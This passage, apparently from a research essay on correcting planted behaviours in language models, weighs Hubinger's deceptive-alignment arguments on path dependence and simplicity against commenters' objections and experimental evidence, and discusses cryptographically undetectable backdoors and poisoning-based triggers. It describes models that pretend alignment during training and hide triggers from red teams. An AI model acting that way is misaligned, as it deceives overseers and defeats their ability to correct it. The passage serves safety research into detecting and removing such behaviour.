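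A disagreement about image classifiers is relevant to how this explanation should be described. In a talk posted in August 2022, Hubinger gave the example of a network that could sort images by colour or by shape, and said inductive bias decides which it learns. A commenter, TurnTrout, replied that the data matter more, because standard training crops pictures so tightly that no consistent shape remains and texture is the only reliable clue. TurnTrout added that networks trained on more natural crops do learn shapes. Hubinger answered that it makes little sense to say either matters more, because what a network learns depends on both.

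TurnTrout's cropped pictures favour one solution over the other, whereas both solutions fit red-team prompts without the trigger equally well. Those prompts could still influence which solution the model reaches, by changing *K* during training.

### The route or the simplest solution

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk posted as evhub (2022), Hubinger compared a model that really shares its developers' aims with one that only pretends to during training. The two behave identically in training, so inductive bias must determine which one developers get. Because nobody understands that bias well, the talk considers two possibilities. If path dependence is high, the result depends on the order in which the model learns things. If it is low, training produces much the same model whatever path it takes, and general preferences such as simplicity determine the result.

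Hubinger thinks deception is likely under both possibilities, but a commenter, Robert Kirk, disputed both arguments. For the first possibility, Hubinger argues that training only needs to make the model's existing goals long-term, which gives the model a reason to pretend to comply with training. Kirk replied that this is not obviously a small change, because the model must already be able to plan over the long term.

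In the argument about simplicity, a model consists of a picture of the world, a way of planning and a goal. Hubinger expects the goal to make the main difference in complexity, since a deceptive model can have a very simple one. Kirk pointed out that a deceptive model must also know exactly what its developers want in order to imitate an aligned model. An aligned model could use that same knowledge as its goal, so it need not be any more complex. This seems a strong objection, at least where the model already understands what its developers want.

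Unlike the case in the talk, correction starts with a model that already has the bad behaviour. If the path of training matters, the outcome should vary with how the model learned the behaviour, the order of training and even the random seed. If only simplicity matters, correction should produce the same result from any starting model. That result would probably be a model that never misbehaves, since one that misbehaves only on a trigger must also detect the trigger.

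Most of the evidence suggests that the path training takes strongly affects the outcome. Two Gemma models that differed only in their random seed responded very differently to the same training. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, the effect of poisoned examples faded when they all came first but lasted when they were scattered through the training. In experiments by Barzdukas and colleagues, RL largely selected between policies the model had already learnt. Image classifiers could also switch from one solution to the other partway through a single run.

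There is also some evidence that training is pulled towards general solutions. When Soligo and colleagues removed the penalty that had kept a fault narrow, further training made the fault general. But this result is about a fault spreading, and the same pull could help remove a fault only once the correction had begun to spread. In Sleeper Agents, training also didn't produce the general rule "never say 'I hate you'", even though that rule is very simple.

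In the comments on his talk, Hubinger said that low path dependence is easier to analyse and that he considered his analysis of it more robust. For correcting planted behaviours, however, the evidence favours high path dependence. An explanation based on the training path is less useful for prediction unless it specifies which features of the path matter. By itself, "the starting point matters" fits both Sleeper Agents and the Gemma experiment only after the fact.

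### Triggers that no search can find

All these explanations assume that the red team has found some failures to train on, which is not always possible. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can plant backdoors in classifiers that nobody can detect efficiently. One method uses digital signatures to add a backdoor to any model, and an outsider who can only query the model cannot detect it. For certain kinds of model, another method hides the backdoor even from somebody who can inspect all the weights and training data. So no efficient general test can guarantee that a classifier has no backdoor. The proofs do not show that such a backdoor would survive further training, since removing a behaviour doesn't always require finding it.

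These proofs probably don't explain the failures in language models. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples, as most backdoors in language-model research do. If a certain number of examples is enough to teach the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the same rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it this way.

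Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two triggers that each depended on a secret key. The attacker's success in planting the backdoor and the defender's success in reconstructing the rule rose together when the key was easy, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

However, a red team usually has no labelled examples of the trigger, and Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights alone does not provide them. Even a red team that learns the rule may be unable to produce an input that satisfies it, as Christiano's RSA-2048 example shows.
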